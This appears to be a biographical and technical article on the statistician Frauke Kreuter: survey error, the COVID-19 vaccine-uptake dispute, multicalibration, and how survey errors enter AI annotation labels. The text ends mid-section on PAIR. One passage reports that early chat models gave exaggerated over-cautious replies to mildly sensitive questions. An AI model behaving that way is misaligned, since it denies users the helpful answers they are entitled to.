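# Frauke Kreuter: career and research, from survey methodology to AI

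## Training, posts and honours

Frauke Kreuter is a German sociologist and statistician who studies how errors arise in data collected from people, and how to measure and correct them. She holds the Chair of Statistics and Data Science in Social Sciences and the Humanities at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) and co-directs the Social Data Science Center at the University of Maryland. In 2024–2025 she was president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional association of US pollsters and survey researchers. She has spent most of her career on surveys, and this work is relevant to AI because developers pay large numbers of people to judge texts, images and the outputs of models. Judging an item on a screen is much like filling in a questionnaire, and people make many of the same errors in both. When the American Association for the Advancement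 of Science (AAAS) elected her a fellow, Kreuter said in the University of Maryland's *Frauke Kreuter Honored as AAAS Fellow* that AI models now need high-quality data, as official statistics do.

Suppose a city wants to know how many adults support a new tram line. The true figure is 50%, with support at 60% among those under 45 and 40% among the rest, and the two groups are equal in size. A pollster rings 500 people from each group, and 100 of the younger and 300 of the older ones answer. If those who answer are typical of their age group, 60 younger and 120 older people say yes, which makes 180 out of 400, or 45%. The missing five points are *nonresponse bias*, the error that arises when people who do not answer differ from those who do on the thing measured. *Weighting* means counting some answers more than others so that a sample resembles the population. Counting each younger answer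 three times as heavily as each older one brings the estimate back to 50%. But if the younger people who answer are unusually keen on trams, say 70% in favour, the weighted figure is 55%, and the error cannot be detected from the poll alone. Some people will also say yes because it seems the polite answer. That is *measurement error*, the gap between the answer recorded and the true value, and weighting by age does not correct it. *Total survey error* is the framework that divides a survey's error by source: whom the sample misses, who does not answer, and what distorts the answers.

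A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. A label is a judgement, such as "hate speech", that a person (an annotator) attaches to an item and that a model learns from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate as better. The problems with the tram poll apply fairly directly to annotation. The annotators may not resemble the people who will use the model, and a bored annotator may click whatever ends the task soonest.

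### From Mannheim to Maryland

Kreuter's German degrees are in sociology and social research methods, and she studied statistics later, in the United States. She took her diploma in sociology at the University of Mannheim in 1996, majoring in empirical methods, with a thesis on students who drop out of the social sciences. The earliest publication in her *Curriculum Vitae* (2012), a 1996 chapter written with the sociologist Reinhard Stockmann, is already about methods, specifically the difficulties of using survey techniques in developing countries.

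From 1997 she worked at the University of Konstanz as a research assistant to Rainer Schnell, a specialist in survey methods who also chaired her dissertation committee. Her thesis, finished in 2001, deals with the problems of measuring fear of crime. She and Schnell also studied a related practical problem, why very similar German surveys of crime victims had produced different results, first in a 1998 contribution to a report for the Federal Ministry of Justice and then in a 2000 journal article. Much of her later work starts from the idea that when nearly identical surveys disagree, at least part of the difference must come from the surveys themselves.

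She then went to the statistics department of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on a German exchange fellowship. "Originally, I intended to spend six months at most in the USA," Kreuter recalled in *Data Science* (2021), a profile that LMU published after appointing her. She stayed on as a postdoc until 2002 and as an adjunct assistant professor until 2004, on leave from Konstanz for most of that time.

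In 2004 Kreuter moved to Maryland's Joint Program in Survey Methodology, which was set up because the US government could not find enough people who knew how to run surveys. The heads of the federal statistical agencies pressed for it in 1990, according to the programme, and in 1992 the National Science Foundation gave $4.1 million over five years to a joint bid by the University of Maryland, the University of Michigan and Westat, a survey company. The programme now has more than 270 graduates in government agencies, universities and research firms. Kreuter rose from assistant professor to associate professor in 2010 and full professor in 2014, and directed the programme from 2016 to 2021. In 2017 the programme revised its master's degree to cover new types of data and renamed it from survey methodology to "Survey and Data Science", according to *Message from the Director* by Katharine Abraham,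 an economist and former commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics who directs the programme today.

### Posts on two continents

From 2010 Kreuter held German and American posts at the same time. The dates below come from Kreuter's *CV* (2022) and, for current posts, from the institutions.

| Years | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Konstanz, assistant (on leave from 2002) | UCLA, postdoc, then adjunct assistant professor |
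| 2004–2010 | none | Maryland, assistant professor |
| 2010–2014 | LMU, professor, on loan to the IAB | Maryland, associate professor |
| 2014–2020 | Mannheim, professor; still head of methods at the IAB | Maryland, professor; programme director from 2016 |
| Since 2020 | LMU, chair; IAB post until 2021 | Maryland, professor; co-director of the Social Data Science Center |

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, connects Kreuter's posts in Germany. It runs large surveys and also works with the agency's administrative data, which are records kept for the agency's own work, such as employment and benefit files. This combination is rare and valuable for a survey methodologist, who can check people's survey answers against the records. In 2010 LMU hired Kreuter as a professor under a cooperation agreement and lent her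 to the IAB to build up its statistical methods department, which advised the institute's researchers on collecting and analysing data and looked for new sources on unemployment and work. She kept that job when she left LMU for a chair at Mannheim in 2014, and gave it up in 2021. The institute made her a research fellow in 2024, according to IAB's *Professor Frauke Kreuter*.

The University of Maryland launched the Social Data Science Center in September 2020 as a joint venture of its social science college and its information school. The centre aims to help researchers access, analyse and use data about human behaviour. Kreuter and the information scientist Brian Butler were the founding co-directors, and Facebook promised support for the first three years (University of Maryland, 2020). One of the centre's first projects was a worldwide COVID-19 symptom survey, run with Facebook and other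 universities.

Kreuter is almost certainly the centre's co-director at present, although Maryland's pages give her different titles. Her official profile, JPSM's *Kreuter, Frauke*, lists her as professor and co-director, and the university's AAAS announcement of 26 March 2026 also lists her as co-director. However, the announcement of a symposium in March 2026 lists her as director, and an old staff page at the Maryland Population Research Center, *Frauke Kreuter, Ph.D*, lists her as a research professor who still heads the IAB group. The start date of her Munich chair is similarly confusing. LMU introduced her as "newly appointed" in August 2021, but the same article dates her return to 2020, as does her CV.

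At LMU she is also deputy head of the statistics department and spokesperson of the AI-HUB@LMU. Her group there, the Social Data Science and AI Lab, is separate from the Maryland centre, though both are abbreviated SoDa. She also leads a research group as a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a joint AI research centre of LMU and the Technical University of Munich. According to MCML's *Research Group Frauke Kreuter*, the group works on fairness in automated decisions, new data sources for social science, missing data, survey methods and natural language processing.

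### Teaching programmes and government data

In 2016 Kreuter founded the International Program in Survey and Data Science, which teaches online for people who have jobs and cannot move to Maryland or Mannheim for two years. Germany's research ministry paid for much of its development, with grants of $1.1 million and then $2.1 million. LMU calls it the first fully online master's programme in the field, and Maryland's online degree now runs within it. Her free online course on questionnaire design drew more than 70,000 learners in its first year, according to *Frauke Kreuter* (2018), a profile in the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News.

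A year later, Kreuter founded the Coleridge Initiative with faculty from New York University and the University of Chicago. It trains city, state and federal officials to use their own agencies' sensitive data in a secure setting. The University of Maryland's *March 10, 2026 SoDa Symposium* (2026) describes a case that shows the need for such training. When unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, Illinois had detailed information on everyone who filed one, but national statistics are published late and give little detail about individual counties. Coleridge and the state's employment department used the claims to build a portal, updated weekly, that shows which local labour markets lost the most jobs and who lost them.

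Since 2016 she has also presented *Dig Deep*, a German podcast on digital change, with Christof Horn.

### Collaborators and books

Kreuter has many co-authors, who can be grouped fairly well by line of work. She and Roger Tourangeau, a survey psychologist, studied how people answer sensitive or tedious questions, often with Stanley Presser, the Joint Program's founding director. She works with Richard Valliant and Jill Dever on sampling and weighting. With Mark Trappmann of the IAB, she compared survey answers with administrative records, and with Florian Keusch of Mannheim, she worked on collecting data through smartphones. Her collaborators on government data include the economist Julia Lane. In 2016, she and Lane shared a National Science Foundation grant with the computer scientist Rayid Ghani to train graduate students.

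Stephanie Eckman has worked with Kreuter on both survey methodology and AI. She took her doctorate in survey methodology at Maryland, wrote with Kreuter about the errors interviewers make when they list addresses, and later became Kreuter's main co-author on labels for AI. By December 2025 she was a principal research scientist at Amazon, and gave a talk at the Maryland centre on what people who collect data for AI can learn from survey research. Kreuter's closest colleagues in AI in Munich are Christoph Kern, who works on machine learning in social science and on algorithmic fairness, and the computational linguist Barbara Plank.

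The books follow the same lines.

- *Kriminalitätsfurcht* (2002) is the dissertation on measuring fear of crime.
- *Datenanalyse mit Stata*, with Ulrich Kohler, teaches data analysis with the statistics program Stata; it first appeared in 2001, reached a fifth German edition in 2016 and also exists in English.
- *Practical Tools for Designing and Weighting Survey Samples* (2013, second edition 2018), with Valliant and Dever, covers how to draw a sample and how to weight it afterwards.
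- *Improving Surveys with Paradata* (2013), which she edited, is about data produced by the act of surveying, such as call records and response times, and what one can do with them.
- *Big Data and Social Science* (2016, second edition 2020), edited with Lane, Ghani and others, is a practical guide for social scientists to methods and tools for large datasets.
- *Total Survey Error in Practice* (2017), edited with Paul Biemer and others, applies the error framework to working surveys.
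- *Interviewer Effects from a Total Survey Error Perspective* (2020), with Kristen Olson and others, takes one source of error, the interviewer, and follows it through.
- *Die Digitale Herausforderung* (2020), with Horn, is for a business readership and concerns digital tipping points that will change companies.

### Honours

In 2013 Kreuter received the Gertrude Cox Award, which goes to statisticians in early or mid-career for breakthroughs in statistical practice. A year later the American Statistical Association made her a fellow for her research in survey methodology, her mentoring of younger researchers and her work across borders. In 2018 she became the first recipient of the association's Link Lecture Award, for helping to advance official statistics through education and her writing on social and economic measurement.

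In 2020 AAPOR gave its book award to Valliant, Dever and Kreuter for *Practical Tools*. Kreuter also received its Warren J. Mitofsky Innovators Award that year, which her CV lists without a citation. The International Statistical Institute elected her a fellow in 2021. In 2022 AAPOR gave her the Policy Impact Award and a second Innovators Award, both for the COVID-19 survey with Facebook. She was later elected president of AAPOR, having already chaired its standards committee and co-chaired its task force on big data. Her presidential address, listed in AAPOR's *Past Presidents* as "Adaptive Integrity of AI Models Aligned with Society", was on a new subject for the office. Earlier presidents on the list had mostly spoken about polls, response rates and the state of the profession.

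Kreuter is the 2026 recipient of the Waksberg Award, which the journal *Survey Methodology* and the American Statistical Association give each year to a prominent survey statistician. Recipients must write a paper reviewing an important topic in the field, and Statistics Canada's *Waksberg Award* lists hers for the journal's December 2026 issue. Tourangeau and Valliant both received the award before her. In March 2026, her AAAS fellowship was announced for contributions to survey methodology and to data standards that improve government statistics. None of the citations for these awards mentions AI. Her reputation rests on surveys and official statistics, and her AI work is too recent to have added much to it.

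### The turn to AI

That work could be dated to 2016, when Kreuter received a German research grant for new methods of classifying jobs and occupations, and $25,000 from Facebook for connecting survey methodology with data science. It could also be dated to her later stay in California, the first step that took her outside survey research. She was a visiting researcher at Facebook from 2018 to 2020, a visiting scholar at Stanford, and in 2019 a visitor at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, for a semester on privacy.

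Research on algorithms followed almost at once. From 2020 she, Kern and Ruben Bach had a grant for a project called FairADM, and all three took part in a larger, $1.6 million project on the consequences of AI for cities. An example in the LMU profile illustrates her thinking at the time. Kreuter said that a Google image search for "university professor" used to return only men, but that in 2019 the results changed within a month to about equal numbers of men and women. The old results were partly right, since Germany still had more male professors than female ones. The new results didn't reflect a change in universities, so anyone using them to study society would have wrongly inferred a sudden shift.

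Facebook supported a good part of her work in this period through the early award, the visiting post and money for the Maryland centre. Its parent company, Meta, also funded a $900,000 privacy project that she led with two Maryland colleagues from 2021. That year she also publicly asked Facebook and Google to make their data easier for researchers to use. Readers of the COVID-19 survey should know about the funding, though it doesn't discredit the work.

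Her first papers on labels and annotators date from 2022 and 2023, and from 2024 her work appeared at machine-learning conferences. In October 2024 the Maryland centre held a "SurvAI-Day" to bring survey researchers together with people who work on language processing. A year later a workshop on the same theme took place in Montreal alongside COLM, a conference on language models. By 2026, *#kreuter*, MCML's running list of news about her group, included papers at most of the large AI conferences. In July of that year Sarah Ball, a researcher in the group, and Phil Hackemann won an outstanding-paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their paper was on the dual-use potential of alignment methods, the techniques for making AI systems act according to human intentions and values.

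## Measuring and correcting errors in surveys

In the tram poll described earlier, 60% of the people called did not answer. Support was 45% among those who answered and 53.3% among those who did not. The nonresponse bias of an average is a simple product:

bias = share of nonrespondents × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

Here the formula gives 0.6 × (45 − 53.3), or −5 points, which is the poll's whole error. A high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. A survey that 80% of people answer is still 6 points off if the other 20% differ from them by 30 points, while a survey that only 10% answer has no bias if the people who refuse are just like those who take part. Pollsters know what share of people didn't respond, but almost never how much those people differ from the ones who did. Much of Kreuter's survey research therefore starts with a search for cases where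 the true answers are already on record.

### Checking answers against records

In a record check, researchers sample from a list that holds the true value for everyone, including the people who will refuse to take part. Suppose an agency's files show that 40% of the people in a sample receive a benefit. Among those who take part, 36% receive it according to the files, but only 33% say they do. The survey alone would give an estimate of 33%, which is 7 points too low. Four of those points are nonresponse bias, because recipients were less willing to take part, and three are measurement error, because some recipients who took part gave a wrong answer.

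In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) studied how accurately people answer embarrassing questions. They asked recent university graduates about creditable and discreditable parts of their academic careers, randomly assigning each person to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. They then compared the answers with university records. Graduates admitted more and answered more accurately on the web than to an interviewer, with the automated telephone system in between. Earlier comparisons had mostly lacked records, so researchers who saw more admissions on the web could not tell whether the web made people more honest or attracted different people. The graduates' own histories also mattered, because a question about bad grades is sensitive only to someone who had them.

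Many people who run surveys suspect that respondents who agree only after many calls give careless answers. If they are right, pursuing these respondents reduces nonresponse error but adds measurement error. The second study, *Nonresponse and measurement error in employment research* (Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann, 2010), tested this on PASS, a German panel study of the labour market and poverty. PASS began with two samples of about 6,000 households each, one of benefit recipients and one of the general population with extra low-income households. Kreuter and her colleagues linked the survey answers to the employment agency's files and to the history of attempts to contact each household.

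The usual internal signs of poor data, such as skipped questions and "don't know" answers, were no more common among people who were hard to reach or reluctant. But when the researchers compared answers with the files, they found that measurement error rose as people became harder to reach and less inclined to respond, according to the IAB's summary of the project. The checks that most survey organisations rely on would have missed this. Whether they should keep calling back depends on whether the extra respondents remove more nonresponse bias than they add in measurement error, which can differ from one question to the next.

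Record checks have their own weakness because they treat the records as true. Groen (2012), in *Sources of Error in Survey and Administrative Data*, lists the 2010 study among those that make this assumption and warns that the assumption may not be appropriate. Administrative data can contain mistakes, and researchers can match a person to the wrong file. An agency may also define a concept differently from the survey, so some apparent misreporting may reflect this difference.

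The contact histories in the PASS study are paradata, the subject of Kreuter's 2013 book. Her CV lists conference sessions on paradata from 2006, a £404,000 British project on their use from 2009 to 2014, and a German grant, from 2018, to model measurement error in web surveys from mouse movements. Paradata are especially useful because call records exist even for people who never answer a question. Researchers can use paradata to learn who is hard to reach, at what hour, and where respondents hesitate, but not what the true answer is. A pause over a question may mean confusion, care or an interruption. Weighting by call records corrects an estimate only if being hard to reach is related to the topic, which is likely for a survey about work and less so for one about trams. Paradata are probably most useful where researchers also have records to check answers against, because they can then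 find out what a pattern of calls or clicks means.

### The COVID-19 survey

Very few surveys have true values to compare their results with, and the COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey had none for most of its questions. In March 2020, Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, which had experience forecasting influenza, approached Facebook with the idea of asking its users about symptoms. Carnegie Mellon ran the American survey, and the University of Maryland ran the worldwide one, which reached more than 200 countries.

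Facebook drew a random sample of its active adult users each day and put an invitation in their news feeds. Americans who clicked on it went to a Carnegie Mellon questionnaire, and Facebook never received their answers. The university sent Facebook only the identifiers of those who had finished, and Facebook calculated a weight for each, according to *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*. The weights first made the respondents resemble Facebook's users in age, gender and some other attributes, and then made them resemble the adult population by state, age and gender. About 40,000 Americans took part per day between 6 April 2020 and 25 June 2022, or about 1% of those invited.

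The organisers wanted this many answers because spotting a local outbreak within days requires a decent sample in every large county. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) report in *Big data, big problems* that the share of respondents who knew someone ill nearby followed official case counts closely for much of the pandemic, and more closely than some indicators drawn from medical claims. Several teams used the survey in forecasts of cases and deaths for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Others used it to study loss of smell as a sign of infection, or the risks of attending school in person.

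When Kreuter and colleagues introduced the survey in 2020, they advised analysts to focus on changes over time. They reasoned that an error that stays the same from week to week disappears when analysts subtract one week's estimate from the next.

### The dispute over vaccine uptake

The CDC's count of vaccine doses gave outside researchers a rare chance to test the survey. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14 points. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses per wave overestimated it by 4 points at that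 time, and the CDC's figure was within the poll's margin of error in 10 of 11 waves.

To explain this they used an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of the co-authors. It splits the error of an unweighted average into three factors, where *N* is the size of the population and *n* the size of the sample:

error = data defect correlation × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the population, between a person's value (vaccinated or not) and whether that person's answer is in the data. It is close to zero in a proper random sample. The square root represents the quantity of data and shrinks as the sample covers more of the population. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population and represents the difficulty of the problem, since an average is easy to estimate when everyone is alike.

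For one week in March 2021, the survey's estimate was 46% and the CDC's was 35.2%, so the error was 0.108. With 249,954 answers in a population of about 255 million adults, the square root in the formula is about 31.9, and σ is √(0.352 × 0.648), or 0.478. Dividing the error by the product of 31.9 and 0.478 gives a data defect correlation of about 0.007.

Even a value that small means that, if everyone answered truthfully, vaccinated adults were about 1.6 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to end up in the weighted sample. A perfectly random sample of only about 20 people would typically be as far off as this survey was. For April, Bradley and colleagues put the equivalent sample size below 10. The conventional margin of error for 250,000 answers is about 0.2 percentage points, so anyone who trusted it would have been almost certain of a wrong number. Bradley and colleagues call this the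 Big Data Paradox.

Facebook did not weight its survey by education or race, which explains part of the overestimate. Even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by almost 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to have had a dose. But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its survey still greatly overestimated vaccination. Bradley and colleagues suspect that partisanship and rural residence, which neither of the two large surveys adjusted for, contributed to the errors.

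Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the American survey at Carnegie Mellon, had replied to an earlier draft of the paper in September 2021. They agreed that the survey overestimated uptake but objected to judging it by one national percentage, since its purpose was to compare places and follow trends. The critics had pointed out that the survey ranked the states poorly in March, when similar vaccination rates made the states hard to rank. In a simulation, a random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank them as well as the survey did. By early May, when vaccination rates differed more between states, the rank correlation between the survey and CDC data had reached 0.8.

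They also showed that the data defect correlation can rise even if people remain just as likely to answer the survey. For example, one of two equally large groups might be four times as likely to answer and twice as likely to be vaccinated. If vaccination rises from 20% to 80% in that group and from 10% to 40% in the other, the true overall rate rises from 15% to 60%, while the survey estimate rises from 18% to 72%. The error grows from 3 to 12 percentage points although the same people answer. Bradley and colleagues concede this point in the published paper. But the example also weakens the defence, because the survey exaggerates the growth in vaccination by a fifth, and subtracting one week's estimate from another's does not remove that error.

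Another objection is that the critics calculated the correlation from the total error, which includes measurement error (wrong answers) as well as missing people. If an intimidating interviewer got everyone in a perfect random sample to claim a vaccination, the formula would show a serious defect in the data although the selection was flawless. The surveys also worded the question differently. Facebook's asked whether respondents had had a vaccination, while Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one option. An unvaccinated person may find the second version easier to answer honestly, but this is a guess, because nobody had tested the two wordings on the same population.

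Later evidence supports both sides on different questions. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the American survey's typical error was about 13 points for the level of vaccination but only 0.7 points for the change from one week to the next. This made the survey about as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for the level and about 10,000 for the change. It also measured differences between women and men much more accurately than levels. Still, between February and May 2021 the true rate rose from about 16% to 62% and the survey's from about 21% to 77%, so the survey exaggerated the increase by about a fifth, as in the two-group example.

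They also examined India, where Maryland's worldwide survey did far worse. It collected about 25,000 responses a week but overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, making it no more accurate than a random sample of two people. Even after weighting, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. A conventional telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week was still off by 14 points.

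The survey served its intended purpose well but measured levels poorly, as its organisers had said in 2020. The critics replied, fairly, that the Delphi group published national vaccination percentages anyway. Kreuter did not dispute the main finding, and in her comment in the same volume of *Nature*, *What surveys really say* (2021), she accepted that larger samples do not protect against bias. Bradley and colleagues thank her in their paper for discussing the surveys with them.

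### One predictor for many populations

Even when weighting works, the weights fit only one population. A hospital that wants to use a study of its own patients to draw conclusions about patients in fifty other hospitals would need new weights for each. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern et al., 2022), whose co-authors include Kreuter and the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Omer Reingold, proposes a way to make the adjustment once.

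The standard method is propensity weighting. The analyst pools data on people from the source (the hospital with the data) and the target (the population of interest), then uses characteristics such as age and sex to estimate each person's probability of coming from the source, called the propensity score, *e*. Each person in the source gets the weight (1 − *e*)/*e*, so people who are typical of the target count more. Every new target requires a new model and access to both sets of data.

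The alternative is to train a model on the source to predict the outcome from people's characteristics, apply it to the people in the target, and average the predictions. However, a model can be right on average and wrong for particular groups. For example, it might predict a 20% risk of death for everybody when the risk is 30% for smokers and 10% for others. These errors cancel in a source that is half smokers, but in a target where 80% smoke, the true rate is 26% and the model still gives 20%.

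The paper's solution is multicalibration, a procedure from research on algorithmic fairness, where the aim was to protect minorities from predictions that are systematically wrong for them.

1. Train an ordinary prediction model on the source.
2. Search the source data for a group, or a weighted mixture of people, for whom the predictions are too high or too low on average.
3. Shift the predictions to remove that error.
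4. Repeat until the search finds no error above a small tolerance.

It works for unknown targets because propensity weights reweight people in the source. If the search covers the weights that would make the source match a given target, the predictions are already right on average under those weights, and therefore in the target, so the analyst doesn't need to know the target in advance. Kim and colleagues prove that the error is at most that of propensity weighting, plus the tolerance and a term for how badly the best available propensity model describes the difference between the populations.

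They tested the method on two US health surveys linked to death records, with about 20,000 adults in each, and used one survey (the source) to estimate 15-year mortality in the other (the target). The true rate was 17.6% in the target, compared with 27.7% in the source. The table gives the errors in percentage points for the whole target and for some groups within it.

| Group | No correction | Propensity weighting | Ordinary predictor | Multicalibrated predictor |
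|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 8.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Black | 4.1 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The multicalibrated predictor generally does well, but it is not the best for every group. For the youngest group, its error of 1.8 points is large relative to a true rate of 2.2%, and propensity weighting gets that group almost exactly right. Weighting also improved for Black adults, to an error of 0.5 points, when the researchers fitted a separate model for them, but the new method is meant to avoid that kind of extra work. A research organisation could publish one predictor, and a town with no money for a study could apply it to data on its own residents. In their slides *Universal Adaptability*, Kern and Kreuter extend the algorithm to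 estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people.

A second test shows one way the method can fail. The researchers used 31,319 interviews from online panels that people had chosen to join to estimate turnout in the 2014 US midterm election, and made the target population increasingly different from the source. When the method used a form of linear regression to search for errors, its estimates stayed close to the truth and had less random variation than those from standard propensity weighting. When it used decision trees, it did well if a decision tree had also generated the difference between the populations, but badly if a logistic model had. An analyst who does not know the target in advance therefore cannot be sure which kind of search to use.

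The more serious limit is that this method, like weighting, assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome in the source and the target. That assumption is false if unvaccinated people skipped the Facebook survey more often than vaccinated people of the same age, sex, education and region. The CDC's count revealed the problem, which recalibrating on the survey's own answers would not have done.

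## Human labels and feedback as survey data

Vaccinated people were more likely than unvaccinated people to end up in the Facebook survey, and collecting more answers did not fix that. Kreuter's central claim about AI is that training data have the same kind of problem. An annotator who decides whether a tweet is hateful, or picks the better of two chatbot answers, is in effect a survey respondent, so errors familiar to survey researchers get into the labels and then the model. *Position*, an ICML paper by Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), was the first to set out this argument in full.

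They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while annotators usually judge other things, often many similar ones in a row. Survey researchers want to estimate a share of the population, whereas developers want a model that can label new items. But in both cases the answers have to be accurate, and the people giving them have to represent the relevant population.

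### From the question to the model

Answering a question takes up to four steps: understanding it, searching memory, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the options. An annotator can go wrong at any of them. When asked which of two answers is more "helpful", one person may look for accuracy and another for a friendly tone. People who are tired or bored often settle for the first acceptable option, which survey researchers call satisficing. Kreuter, Tourangeau and others found that some respondents even learn to answer "no" when a "yes" brings follow-up questions. RLHF consists largely of opinion questions, which are especially prone to error because people often form an opinion only when asked.

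The choice of annotators matters when whatever draws people to the work also affects their labels. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely both to take a job labelling photos of possible parking violations and to see violations in them. Of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. That doesn't prove bias by itself, but people in Manila and Ohio are less likely to agree about what is offensive than about which summary is clearer.

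Developers turn these judgements into a training signal with a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, dates from 1952 and is known as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose a user asks about a headache. Answer A says to see a doctor, and answer B explains the likely causes. Half the population are worriers, and 80% of them prefer A, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 45% prefer A, so A should score 0.20 lower than B. But if three quarters of the annotators are worriers, 62.5% of all annotators prefer A, and A scores 0.51 higher. Training then steers the chatbot towards A, even though most of the population prefers B.

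Data collection methods have visibly affected how real models behave. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that early chat models at the AI company Anthropic kept giving the same exaggerated replies to even remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. They attributed this to too much training for harmlessness relative to helpfulness, which they found unsurprising given how they had collected the data. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Companies can also filter a finished model's outputs, but theoretical work by Kreuter's group suggests that such external filters have limits.

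### Five versions of one task

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling task alone changes the labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 917 people in the US through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a job labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every version used the same definitions and 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet. The researchers trained separate models on the labels from each version and tested them all against labels from all five. Accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right.

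| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
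| E: all tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators used each label least often in version A, which is probably the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Survey researchers see this pattern in "tick all that apply" questions, where many people tick one or two boxes and move on. In versions D and E, annotators went through the whole batch twice and used each label less often when it came second. Fatigue may explain this, but the experiment couldn't separate it from other explanations.

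Eckman and colleagues overstate the result when they treat this experiment as a clear case of survey research improving training data. Nobody knows the true labels, so a version that produces more hate speech labels is not necessarily better, and Kern and colleagues concluded that no version was clearly superior. The models' accuracy differed by at most three percentage points. The result is also an early one, from models based on BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. The effect on a current LLM could be larger or smaller.

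### People checking an AI's work

Developers can save money by having a model suggest labels and paying people to check them. In *Bias in the Loop*, published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what makes the checkers miss errors. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a £0.75 bonus.

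Participants who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, much as survey respondents say "no" to avoid follow-up questions. But they rejected fewer correct figures too, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The bonus and the first three suggestions made no real difference.

Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier in a separate survey, predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 of the participants had taken the earlier survey. Researchers also can't assign attitudes at random, so something else sceptics have in common may explain the link.

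How often people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. A company that wants reliable checks might gain more from hiring people who know the subject than from redesigning the screen.

Everyone in this study saw suggestions, so it can't show how well people would have done without them. A hiring experiment included that comparison. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose alone, but followed a severely biased AI's picks around 90% of the time.

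### Correcting labels and explaining disagreement

Weighting is the standard way to correct for an unrepresentative survey sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted it to labels in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) copies labels from groups with too few annotators. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators.

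If a population is half type A and half type B, but six A annotators and three B annotators label each tweet, the weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Only the ratio matters, so a researcher can multiply both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, then use each A label once and each B label twice. If one A annotator and all three B annotators call a tweet offensive, the raw share is 4 out of 9, or 44%. Duplicating the B labels raises the share to 7 out of 12, or 58%, as it would be with equal numbers of each type.

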